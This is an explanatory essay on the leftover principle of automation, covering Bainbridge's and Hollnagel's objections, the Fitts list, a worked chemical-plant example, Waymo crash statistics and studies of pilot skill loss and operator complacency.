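# The leftover principle: automating what can be automated and leaving people the rest

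## What the leftover principle says and the case for it

The leftover principle is a rule for dividing work between people and machines. Designers who follow it automate every task that a machine can do at an acceptable cost and give people the rest. Many engineers apply it without knowing it has a name. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have criticised it for decades, and most of the argument is about whether people can do the tasks that automation leaves them.

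Any system that combines people and machines needs a rule like this one for deciding who does what, a decision specialists call function allocation. An airliner, for example, has to stay on its route and at the right height, and either the pilots or the automation can handle each task. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes the usual split. The pilots handle both tasks during takeoff, may give height to the automation in the climb, often hand over both in cruise, and may take one back for the descent. Function allocation also affects training and equipment. If the designers of a plant give temperature control to a machine, they have less reason to train anyone to do it by hand, and they may not even fit the valve a person would need.

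Inagaki, following a 1991 classification by the engineer William Rouse, distinguishes three traditional ways to divide tasks between people and machines. Designers can compare people with machines on each task and pick the better performer, usually with the help of the Fitts list, a 1951 inventory of human and machine strengths. They can automate everything the technology allows, which is leftover allocation in the strict sense. Or they can automate a task only where that costs less than hiring a person, which Inagaki calls economic allocation. In practice, leftover and economic allocation tend to merge, because an engineer who says a machine can't do a job often means it would cost too much.

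### Where the rule comes from

Robert W. Bailey named the practice "leftover allocation" in a 1982 textbook, *Human Performance Engineering*, but the reasoning is older. Alphonse Chapanis, one of the founders of human factors, set it out in a 1970 chapter on systems engineering, which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel quotes at length in *Human factors for engineers*. Chapanis observed that "the engineer tries to mechanize or automate every function that can be", and defended this practice while acknowledging that many human factors specialists had written against it. Chapanis argued that machines do a great many things faster, more reliably and with fewer errors than people, and that labour is expensive, and concluded that these facts together "make it reasonable to mechanize everything that can be mechanized".

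The leftover principle is advice, but Chapanis started from a description of what engineers were already doing. He had thought about what people are good at, since he and nine others had written the report that contained the Fitts list.

According to Hollnagel, designers did not always recognise their approach to automation as an approach, and historians of the field have mostly labelled it afterwards. Hollnagel (2023), in *Human factors in control*, sketches two ways a company can arrive at leftover allocation without choosing it. In one, engineers add automation whenever a new technology offers an improvement. In the other, investigators blame a person for an accident, and the company automates the task that the person got wrong. Each step may be sensible, but nobody at any step designs the job that the remaining people will have.

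### The rule at work in an invented plant

Suppose a company runs a small chemical plant that makes its product in separate batches instead of a continuous stream. The work consists of eight tasks. The engineers can price a machine for six of them and estimate the labour each would save, but nobody knows how to build a machine for the other two. All the figures are illustrative, in thousands of dollars a year.

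| Task | Cost of automating | Labour saved | Net gain | Who does it under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the temperature | 20 | 60 | +40 | Machine |
| Run the normal valve sequence | 15 | 40 | +25 | Machine |
| Log readings | 2 | 10 | +8 | Machine |
| Raise alarms | 10 | 25 | +15 | Machine |
| Load small lots | 50 | 8 | −42 | People |
| Start up after maintenance | 90 | 12 | −78 | People |
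| Check that the controller works | No known method | – | – | People |
| Diagnose unfamiliar faults | No known method | – | – | People |

The company automates the first four tasks, spending 47 and saving 135, for a net gain of 88. If it ignored the cost test and automated everything technically possible, it would also buy the loading machine and the automatic start-up, lose 120 on them, and end up 32 worse off than if it had automated nothing.

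If the savings add up, no other selection from the six priced tasks can save more than 88. Leaving out any of the four automated tasks would give up a gain, and adding either of the other two would bring a loss. This is the rule's economic strength, but the savings add up only if automating one task doesn't change the cost or difficulty of the others.

People keep four tasks that have little in common. Loading small lots is manual work that is awkward for a machine. Starting up after maintenance is occasional and takes some skill. It is harder still to notice that the automation has gone wrong, and to work out what to do about a fault that no one planned for. This split is fairly realistic, since Bainbridge (1983) mentions process plants where normal running and shut-down may be automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions stay manual.

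The arithmetic doesn't take into account whether the operators can do these four tasks. The answer would still be 88 if they were hopeless at diagnosing faults. In *Human factors for engineers*, Hollnagel complains that the principle contains no explicit assumptions about human abilities, beyond the hope that people will manage.

### The case for the rule

Defenders of the rule would say this is less serious than it looks, because somebody has to do the leftover tasks under any scheme, and the company in the example is at least 88 richer and can spend some of that on training.

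They can also point to a long record of machines doing the automated part better than people did. The standard example is James Watt's flying-ball governor, which has two weights spinning on a shaft driven by the steam engine. When the engine speeds up, the weights swing outward and close the steam valve a little; when it slows, they drop back and open the valve. Before the governor, a person had to work the valve. The governor responds to smaller changes in speed than a person can detect, and it works equally well at any hour. *Human factors for engineers* explains that even a person giving the job full attention could not match it, and that people don't give monotonous jobs their full attention for long. Machines are also faster, so once they set the pace of a process, a person in the middle of it holds everything else up.

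Another argument for the principle is that people are a major source of failure, so designers should take them out of the system where they can. Hollnagel calls this the technocentric view and rejects it, but it has some basis. A valve sequencer doesn't skip steps through fatigue, as a human operator might.

The leftover principle also gives engineers a rule they can use. An engineer can get a quotation for a temperature controller and look up an operator's wages. Matching tasks to the strengths of people and machines requires much more information. Inagaki cites the engineer Thomas Sheridan's remark that the Fitts list needs data specific to each context, and that these data mostly don't exist. A company is unlikely, for example, to have measured how well its night shift exercises judgement.

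Finally, the remainder shrinks. Hollnagel describes control work at four levels:

- Tracking keeps a quantity within narrow limits from moment to moment, as the governor does.
- Regulating takes a process from one state to another, such as getting a pump running.
- Monitoring follows how the whole system behaves and selects plans to keep it within bounds.
- Targeting sets the goals.

Automation began with tracking and has since moved up to regulating and monitoring, and in some cases to decisions about goals. Hollnagel presents this as an erosion of the operator's role. A defender of the leftover principle can read the same history as progress. If the price of the loading machine in the invented plant fell from 50 to 7, the calculation would favor the machine, and people would lose that task as well. On this view, an awkward set of leftover tasks is temporary and can be fixed with more automation.

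The most serious worry about the leftover principle is that a person may be unable to take over when the automation fails or meets a case it can't handle. If the automation is complete, nobody ever has to take over, so the worry no longer applies. Hollnagel writes that this reasoning makes good sense, provided that designers automate only what they can automate completely. He adds that such systems are "few and far between", because their designers would have to anticipate every possible condition.

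### Driverless cars

Driving once looked like a poor candidate for complete automation, but it has become the best public test of that condition. The engineering body SAE International sorts automated driving into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching but must take over when alerted. At Level 4, the car does all the driving without human supervision, but only within set conditions, such as particular areas or weather.

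Levels 2 and 3 are what the leftover principle produces when engineers apply it to a half-finished technology: the machine drives, and the person gets the takeover. Google's self-driving project, which later became the company Waymo, tried this around 2013 with employees as its test drivers on highways. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that cameras in the cars had caught people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at speed. The company dropped the feature and worked only on cars that would need no driver. Waymo still put trained test drivers in its cars during development. What it declined to do was give the supervising job to the public. Carmakers that do sell Level 2 systems face the same difficulty, since the monotony of supervision tires people's attention and many of them trust the system too much, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless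 cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund.)

The results for Waymo's cars are good. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study, compared them with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The two sets of crashes were hard to compare because robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes. So the researchers read the companies' account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads, 159 met that standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no driver.

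Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles without a driver, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, over about 222 billion miles. The driverless rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 75%. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes. The researchers' judgements about what counts would have to be badly wrong to close a gap that large.

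Other parts of the comparison need more careful interpretation. The researchers excluded freeway driving from the human data because Waymo's cars did not use freeways in those years. Even so, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, against 8% of the human ones. Waymo may simply have driven more on low-speed streets, but nobody publishes the mileage needed to check. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Injury crashes were 81% rarer, but about half of the Waymo cars that crashed had no one inside who could be injured. No one died in a Waymo crash in the study, though human drivers would be expected to have only about one fatal crash over that distance. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower crash rate does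 not show that Waymo drives as well as a careful person.

More recent figures from Waymo also show fewer crashes than with human drivers. Its cars had logged 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, more than five times the mileage in the IIHS study. Across five metropolitan areas, the company reports an injury crash rate 82% below the human benchmark and a rate of crashes with serious injuries or worse 95% below it. Crash rates miss some failures. Smart Cities Dive notes that the cars have driven into flooded streets, passed stopped school buses and got in the way of emergency vehicles.

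This is strong evidence that complete automation can outperform people at a task once thought to need them, but weaker evidence for the leftover principle as engineers usually practise it. Someone applying the principle in 2013 would have automated highway driving, because that was what the technology could do, and left the driver to watch. Waymo instead automated all of the driving in a few places, and so came close to meeting Hollnagel's condition.

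Waymo's cars come close to full automation, but people still have work to do. The company employs remote staff whom a car can contact when it encounters something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. According to Waymo's 2024 description, they look at the car's camera views and respond with information or a suggested path, while the software keeps control of the driving. This is much easier than grabbing the wheel at 60 mph, because the car can usually wait for a response.

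On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to remote staff for confirmation. The company said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a surge of requests had created a backlog. Some cars sat waiting for a reply and added to the congestion. On an ordinary day these requests arrive one at a time from around the city, but the power cut made hundreds of intersections ambiguous at once, with no more staff available to answer.

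## Bainbridge's and Hollnagel's objections, and how they have been tested

The best-known objection to the leftover principle is that automation can take away the practice and knowledge people need for the tasks it leaves them. Hiring doesn't fix this problem, as it could Waymo's backlog during the power cut, which was mostly due to a shortage of staff. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the objection in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mostly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

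Bainbridge was writing four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. According to Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, investigators had found that operator errors helped cause the accident, and managers, designers and regulators called for systems without operators. Bainbridge disagreed, arguing that the more advanced the automation, the more may depend on the operator.

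### What automation does to the leftover tasks

Bainbridge described a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to remove them. She suspected that designers' own mistakes caused many operating problems, though she admitted that people with figures on this were reluctant to publish them. Her main point was that this designer still leaves operators the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, which she called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". In a highly automated plant, these tasks amount to watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

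An operator who takes over from the automation needs manual control skills. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles quickly, while beginners overshoot and the output swings around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so a once-skilled operator who has spent years monitoring a machine may perform like a beginner. Lack of practice also makes diagnosis harder, because when the readings swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsiness. Taking over probably also requires more skill than usual, since the automation has just failed to handle the situation.

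Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge thought that operators come to understand a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience.

Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants manually would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over quickly from a machine doesn't have that time.

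Bainbridge cites laboratory work on vigilance, published in 1950, to argue that even highly motivated people can't monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

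Bainbridge's most ambitious claim is that a person monitoring a computer's decisions has "an impossible task". Engineers often install a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster. The operator then can't verify in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why anyone should rely on that judgement to approve them.

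This argument is too strong as a general claim, because people can often recognise a bad result without being able to produce a good one. An operator who could never calculate the best heating schedule can still see that a vessel is boiling over. The argument is strongest when a bad decision looks much like a good one or its effects show up too late to reverse.

Bainbridge also thought this kind of work was bad for the people doing it, because it is boring and carries a lot of responsibility. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

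### Her remedies

Bainbridge recommended changes to automated systems rather than an end to automation. She wanted alarms for any rare event that people must notice quickly, and if necessary alarms on the alarms, though she warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse operators. She also wanted automation to fail obviously. A controller that keeps a tank full by opening the inlet wider will hide a growing leak until the inlet can open no further, so the system should report unusual corrections as well as unusual levels. If operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

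Operators could preserve their skill by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that is impractical, they need a simulator, which has to be realistic if the job calls for fast, accurate reactions. But trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to cover general strategies for solving problems, and she found it odd that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them for intelligence.

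Her answer is different for failures that develop within a few seconds, as they can in some nuclear reactors, because a person has no time to work out what is happening. Bainbridge says that engineers must then provide a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that they shouldn't build the plant if they can't do so and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. With slower failures, operators can gain time with responses they have rehearsed until they are automatic. Automatic shutdown is an option for processes that are cheap and simple to stop, but not for an aircraft in flight.

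Bainbridge agrees with defenders of the leftover principle that some dangerous tasks need more automation, but she disagrees about the cost of training. A defender can say that the company with the eight-task plant has money left over for training, while Bainbridge expects training to cost more as the automation improves. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get practice on the job, so the operators who need the most expensive training may be those whose machines hardly ever fail.

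### Hollnagel's objection to the rule itself

Bainbridge's argument is mostly about what happens to operators after a company automates, while Hollnagel objects to how designers decide what to automate. In his 2023 slides, Hollnagel compares the main principles of function allocation by the model of the operator behind each. In the approach based on relative strengths, the operator is an information processor with limited but stable abilities, whereas for the leftover principle he lists the model as "None".

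He and the engineer David Woods explained why this matters in their 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems*, in a passage quoted on the software engineering blog Kitchen Soap. Giving people whatever machines can't do implicitly treats people as extremely flexible machines, better than any technology at whatever is left. Some of the leftover tasks are too minor to be worth automating, such as sweeping the floor. Others are too complex, rare or irregular to automate, and may include tasks that the designers never imagined. The second group is much more worrying, because nobody can design a display or a training course for a task they haven't thought of.

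Complete automation would avoid the problem, but Hollnagel and Woods doubt that it exists anywhere.

Some of the unimagined work is getting the technology to function. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe a study of operating rooms that had introduced a new system for monitoring patients during heart-lung bypass. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, staff had to reconfigure the display before each operation by plugging in cables, labelling channels, zeroing the sensors and calling up the right window. They did this so regularly that they began calling the result the "normal" screen.

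Hollnagel and Dekker also discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had software that could push the nose down, added partly to make the plane handle like earlier 737s. Boeing insisted that pilots moving from those models needed no extra training, and before the first crash, in 2018, neither pilots nor airlines knew the software existed. When it pushed the nose down in error on that flight, the crew had to take over from automation they didn't know about, and manual practice would not have taught them about it.

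A defender could revise the rule to say that engineers should automate whatever saves money, provided that people can still do the rest. Kitchen Soap quotes the researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens making much the same point in 2000. They accept low cost as a reason to automate so long as human performance in the whole system doesn't suffer, and warn that it sometimes does. The condition is sensible, but it removes much of the rule's appeal, because engineers could apply the original knowing only prices and wages. To apply the revised rule, they would also need experiments to learn how automating one task affects people's performance at the others.

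*Envisioning Emergent Behaviors of Socio-Technical Systems Based on Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hirose, 2020) names the leftover principle and studies it with a computer model of steel production. The model helped explain why a piece of know-how passed down among steelworkers works. But the study had no human subjects, so it can't show whether new workers would acquire that know-how in a more automated mill. The most useful evidence comes from studies of monitoring, skill loss and takeover that test people working with machines.

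### Watching a reliable machine

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well 40 people monitored automation in a computer flight simulation. In four 30-minute sessions, the participants steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions the routine failed to detect. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

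After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at catching what it missed. The researchers called this complacency. The result supports Bainbridge's claim that people stop checking a machine that has worked acceptably for a long time, and suggests that the decline can begin quickly. But some people in the constant group had a routine with low reliability throughout, so predictability seems to have mattered as well as good performance.

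In another condition, the participants only had to monitor, and they caught the failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. This is some evidence against the idea that boredom alone makes people miss failures. In this experiment, people missed them when they also had two other jobs to do, and paying less attention to a machine that seems to be working is a fairly reasonable way to handle those jobs.

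The result doesn't refute the half-hour limit, because no session lasted longer than half an hour. Failures also had to be common enough for the researchers to count, whereas an operator in a good plant may wait months for one. The experiment therefore can't test Bainbridge's claim that unaided monitoring for rare faults is "humanly impossible". It does support her claim that people stop checking a machine that has worked acceptably for a long time, but only for people who had other work to do besides monitoring.

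Being in control seems to help people notice faults. Strauch describes work by Wickens and Kessel, who found that people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automated one. Hollnagel says in his slides that if the machine both detects and corrects problems, people lose information about what the system is doing, and so lose control of it.

### What airline pilots forget

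Bainbridge expected both manual and mental skills to fade. The best test of this is Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They put 16 working airline pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away parts of the automation. All 16 had practised hand-flying extensively in their early training. Only two said that they still flew at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director is a display that tells the pilot which way to steer.)

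The pilots' manual flying skills had held up fairly well. During arrival, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds when flying without either aid, compared with 8% on full automation, and the researchers found no significant link between the level of automation and errors in that phase. With only 16 pilots, the researchers could easily have missed a modest loss of skill. Pilots did worst when they combined manual and automatic control. When they broke off a landing and climbed away, they missed 38% of speed assignments while steering by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle, but only 6% with the autopilot and flight director both off.

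Navigation was much worse. Without the flight computer and its map, the pilots had to use radio beacons, which none of them had practised recently. All but one could still tune the equipment, but the pilots struggled to keep track of where they were and what to do next. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point for abandoning the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe height. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error.

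The researchers then introduced three instrument faults, having secretly switched off the system that would normally warn of them.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was skewed | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
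| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

The pilots found it easier to notice a problem than to handle it. In the airspeed case, half of them set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures, a concern similar to Bainbridge's complaint about simulators.

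The researchers also asked pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight about 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but difficulty with navigation could also make pilots quicker to stop following the automation.

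The study didn't test the same pilots before they spent years with automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. In an older experiment, from 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their control skills, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had declined significantly.

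Together these studies support Bainbridge on knowledge and diagnosis more than on manual control. They also weaken one of her remedies, because a pilot who turns off the autopilot and follows the flight director is practising the skill that lasts best. Navigating by beacons and diagnosing strange readings probably need the practice more.

The good results for manual control may not last, either. These pilots learned to fly by hand before they came to rely on automation, and Bainbridge thought automated systems depended on the skills of the generation that had first worked manually. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply if airlines cut back on basic hand-flying training.

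### Does more automation make failures worse?

If Bainbridge is right, the more a machine does for people, the worse they should cope when it fails. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise their earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies, which found that more automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse performance after a failure and a poorer grasp of what the system was doing.

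The meta-analysis used a rank correlation, on which +1 means that performance improved with every increase in automation and −1 means that it got worse every time. The average was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for performance after a failure, which only nine of the studies measured. The trade-off was sharper when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. These figures measure the direction and consistency of the effect, not its size, so a designer couldn't use them to weigh a rare bad takeover against years of better routine work.

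Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, which would make it risky to apply such results to a control room. They then tested the effect on licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they reported that operators' awareness of the situation rose with more automation. They found no sign of the expected changes in workload or in performance after a failure.

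This result is weaker evidence against Bainbridge than it appears, because the fault was in the plant, where a valve failed to close. The automation, a computerised system that helped crews carry out test procedures, worked throughout. Wickens and colleagues point out that an aid that keeps working may well help people manage a fault somewhere else. They also object that the awareness test had operators say which readings were important, when it should have had them say what the readings were, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did show signs of the trade-off.

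The first of these objections is the strongest. Bainbridge worried about what people do when the machine they rely on stops working or gives bad advice, and the control-room study didn't create that situation. The study is still good evidence that more automation needn't leave skilled crews confused about a plant while the automation works. Whether the lumberjack effect holds for experienced operators remains open, as Wickens and colleagues accept.

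The results of driving research are also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. To test Bainbridge's argument more directly, researchers could give experienced operators an aid for several months and then, without warning, have it issue a wrong instruction.

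## The alternatives: dividing by strengths, or so that people keep control

Designers who don't want to leave people an arbitrary set of tasks have two main alternatives. Compensatory allocation gives each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. Complementary allocation divides tasks so that people keep the skill and understanding they need to control the whole process. This can mean giving people work that a machine would do better.

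### The Fitts list

Designers who compare strengths usually start from the Fitts list. It comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), which lists 11 abilities at which either people or machines were then better. Paul Fitts edited the report, which a group of psychologists wrote to help the US government plan research on air traffic control.

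| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
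| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some of this came from measurements. The eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. Disoriented pilots with only their instruments to go by took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft, and an autopilot would have reacted much faster. The authors admitted that some of their other answers were little better than informed opinion. They also compared people only with "present-day machines", and warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do.

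The same chapter contains warnings that most users of the list have forgotten. Fitts and his co-authors considered having people monitor the automation and take over in an emergency, and thought this would often work badly. Long periods of inactivity make people bored and inattentive. A controller who has to take over needs to know what the traffic is doing now and what it was doing shortly before. Fitts's group also expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some of their manual skill.

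They proposed that machines should generally monitor people instead. Equipment could, for example, prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They also wanted people to have active tasks, which would keep them alert and proficient. The chairman of the committee that submitted the report expected some readers to dispute that people are poor monitors, and said that research could settle the question.

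So Fitts and his colleagues had anticipated much of Bainbridge's argument 32 years before she made it. But none of these warnings is among the 11 statements, so a designer who read only that list would have missed them. They also said that they had not dealt directly with how people would maintain their skills.

### Objections to dividing by strengths

In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan objected to dividing tasks by comparing people with machines. To make the comparison, he argued, a designer has to describe the task in terms that fit both, such as speed or accuracy, and an engineer can use that description to build a machine. To the extent that a person is comparable to a machine, Jordan wrote, "we do not really need him any more". If he is right, compensatory allocation turns into the leftover principle, because machines get every task that somebody can specify and people get the rest.

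Jordan's argument fails logically because describing a task is not enough to build a machine for it. A researcher can score people and computers on recognising faces without knowing how either of them does it. The argument has still held up well as a forecast. The list's main defenders, de Winter and Dodou (2011), reply in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that the list credits people with abilities nobody could describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. That was a good answer in 1963, but it is a poor one now because, as they acknowledge, machine learning has given computers a form of inductive reasoning.

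Fitts came to a similar view. In 1962 he wrote that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, engineers should be able to build a machine that does it as well or better. He also said he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

Bainbridge's objection was more practical. She said the list leaves out how the person and the computer will work together, and how to keep the operator skilled and motivated. She cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse when a computer helped the operators, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Comparing the person and the computer at each task in advance would not have revealed this problem, because checking the computer only became a task once the computer was introduced.

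Dekker and Woods (2002) turn this into a general objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argue that a better list of what people and machines do well would not help, because automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They say designers who use such lists make the substitution assumption, that a machine can replace a person in one task without changing the other tasks. Hollnagel and Dekker say that substitution generally works only when the parts don't interact and don't wear appreciably.

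The assumption is easy to miss in the eight-task plant. Operators who hold the temperature by hand learn how a healthy batch behaves. Once a machine holds it, they find it harder to tell whether the controller is working, even though the task of checking it hasn't changed. The company's net gain of 88 depends on the same assumption, so switching from the leftover principle to the Fitts list doesn't avoid the problem.

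Some of the criticism is unfair to Fitts. Hollnagel and Dekker attribute to him the complaint that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself", and treat it as a founding idea of the field. The sentence comes from an early nineteenth-century mechanics textbook, and the committee chairman quoted it in his foreword to illustrate an attitude that psychologists were abandoning. He said psychologists increasingly accepted that "machines should be made for men".

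### The case for the list

According to de Winter and Dodou, critics have mistaken the list for an engineering method. De Winter and Dodou treat it as a scientific theory of which tasks designers automate, and judge that it does fairly well on standards such as simplicity, plausibility and fit with the facts. In most automated systems, machines collect data and handle routine control, while people diagnose problems, plan and make decisions.

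This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the leftover principle leads to much the same pattern. Routine tasks are both the ones machines do best and the easiest to automate. To tell which principle designers follow, researchers would need cases where a machine is cheaper than a person but worse at the job, such as a telephone menu that replaces a good receptionist. Even if researchers knew exactly how designers divide tasks, that would not show that designers should keep dividing them that way.

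De Winter and Dodou argue more convincingly against the alternatives. They say that theories of complementarity are hard to prove wrong and don't give a designer a way to decide whether to automate a particular task. The advice to keep people in control is little help to an engineer deciding whether to buy a valve sequencer.

### Complementary allocation

Hollnagel defines the complementarity principle as allocating functions to retain people's skills and support their control of the process. He also proposes a more specific form, function congruence, in which human and machine tasks overlap on purpose. People's needs and abilities vary with the situation, so designers should make it possible to shift work between people and machines. Designers start from the goals of the whole system and the functions it requires, not a list of abilities.

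Nuclear plants already have some overlap of this kind. If a tube in a steam generator ruptures, the reactor should shut down automatically, and the operator shuts it down by hand if it doesn't. The operator then follows a procedure to isolate the damaged generator, which involves closing several valves and redirecting water. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role…* (2025), by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, suggests that automation could do some of those steps while the operator concentrates on harder decisions.

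Every division of the work has a cost, which Hollnagel sets out for two jobs, noticing problems and correcting them:

- If people do both, they stay involved but may become overloaded and slow the system down.
- If people notice problems and a machine corrects them, control improves but people may lose their grasp of the process.
- If a machine notices problems and people correct them, the work is less monotonous but people pay less attention.
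- If a machine does both, the system copes well with the conditions its designers planned for, but people lose understanding and skill.

Function congruence is attractive because a crew can move between these arrangements. But each time work returns to a person, that person has to take over, and everyone has to know who is now doing what. Frequent, planned handovers would at least give people practice.

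Supporters of complementary allocation also think better of human inconsistency than engineers usually do. Hollnagel and Dekker consider variation in how people work an indispensable asset, because designers can't foresee all the conditions of real work and people have to compensate for what the design misses. They argue that human factors specialists treat this variation as a liability, to be reduced through training, procedures, design and automation.

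In Hollnagel's example from air traffic control, an instruction to an arriving aircraft takes 4.7 seconds in the official phrasing and 3.0 seconds in the shortened form that a controller actually used. At 50 arrivals an hour, with about 14 transmissions each, saving even one second per transmission frees more than 11 minutes of radio time every hour. The official phrasing is there to prevent misunderstandings, so shortening it may carry some risk. Hollnagel accepts that people's adjustments are always approximate, and that the same adjustments that make everyday work succeed sometimes make it go wrong. The example is a good reason to leave people some freedom in how they do a task, but it doesn't settle which tasks they should have.

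Some researchers have tried to make the principle easier to apply. *KOMPASS* (Grote, Ryser and colleagues, 2000) presented a method for complementary allocation in automated work systems, and other researchers have used the method to evaluate a just-in-time delivery system in manufacturing.

Direct comparisons of the three rules are scarce. Hirose, whose steel-production study dealt with the leftover principle, also simulated the other two rules. For compensatory allocation, he modelled an air crash and tracked how workable the crew's procedures remained as the situation changed. He concluded that designers need to test a fixed division of tasks against changing conditions. For complementary allocation, he modelled Level 3 cars in situations with little time to react, and concluded that drivers must stay involved even when the car does most of the driving.

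The rules can't be ranked from these simulations, because Hirose studied each one in a different industry. He also built his models on a method Hollnagel developed, and the results depend partly on how the modeller thinks the tasks affect one another. The result for driving is a reason to doubt Level 3 in particular.

### The three rules in the chemical plant

Compensatory allocation changes surprisingly little in the eight-task plant. Machines are better at holding the temperature, running the normal valve sequence, logging readings and raising alarms. People are probably better at loading small lots, starting up after maintenance and diagnosing unfamiliar faults. The leftover principle divided these tasks the same way, using only prices.

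The two rules would lead to different choices if the machines changed. If the automatic start-up worked better than people, the company would buy it under compensatory allocation and lose 78 a year. If the loading machine became cheap but stayed clumsier than a person, the company would buy it only under the leftover principle. Checking the controller is hard to assign using the Fitts list, because no machine can do it and Fitts and his colleagues thought in 1951 that people were poor monitors. As de Winter and Dodou acknowledge, the list ignores tasks that neither people nor machines do well.

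A designer using complementary allocation would start with the hardest leftover tasks and work out what operators need to know to do them. To check the controller or diagnose a strange fault, operators need to know how the process responds when somebody changes the heating or opens a valve. They could learn this by holding the temperature and running the valves themselves, the two tasks that the company gained most by automating. So the company could keep both machines but have operators run one batch in six by hand.

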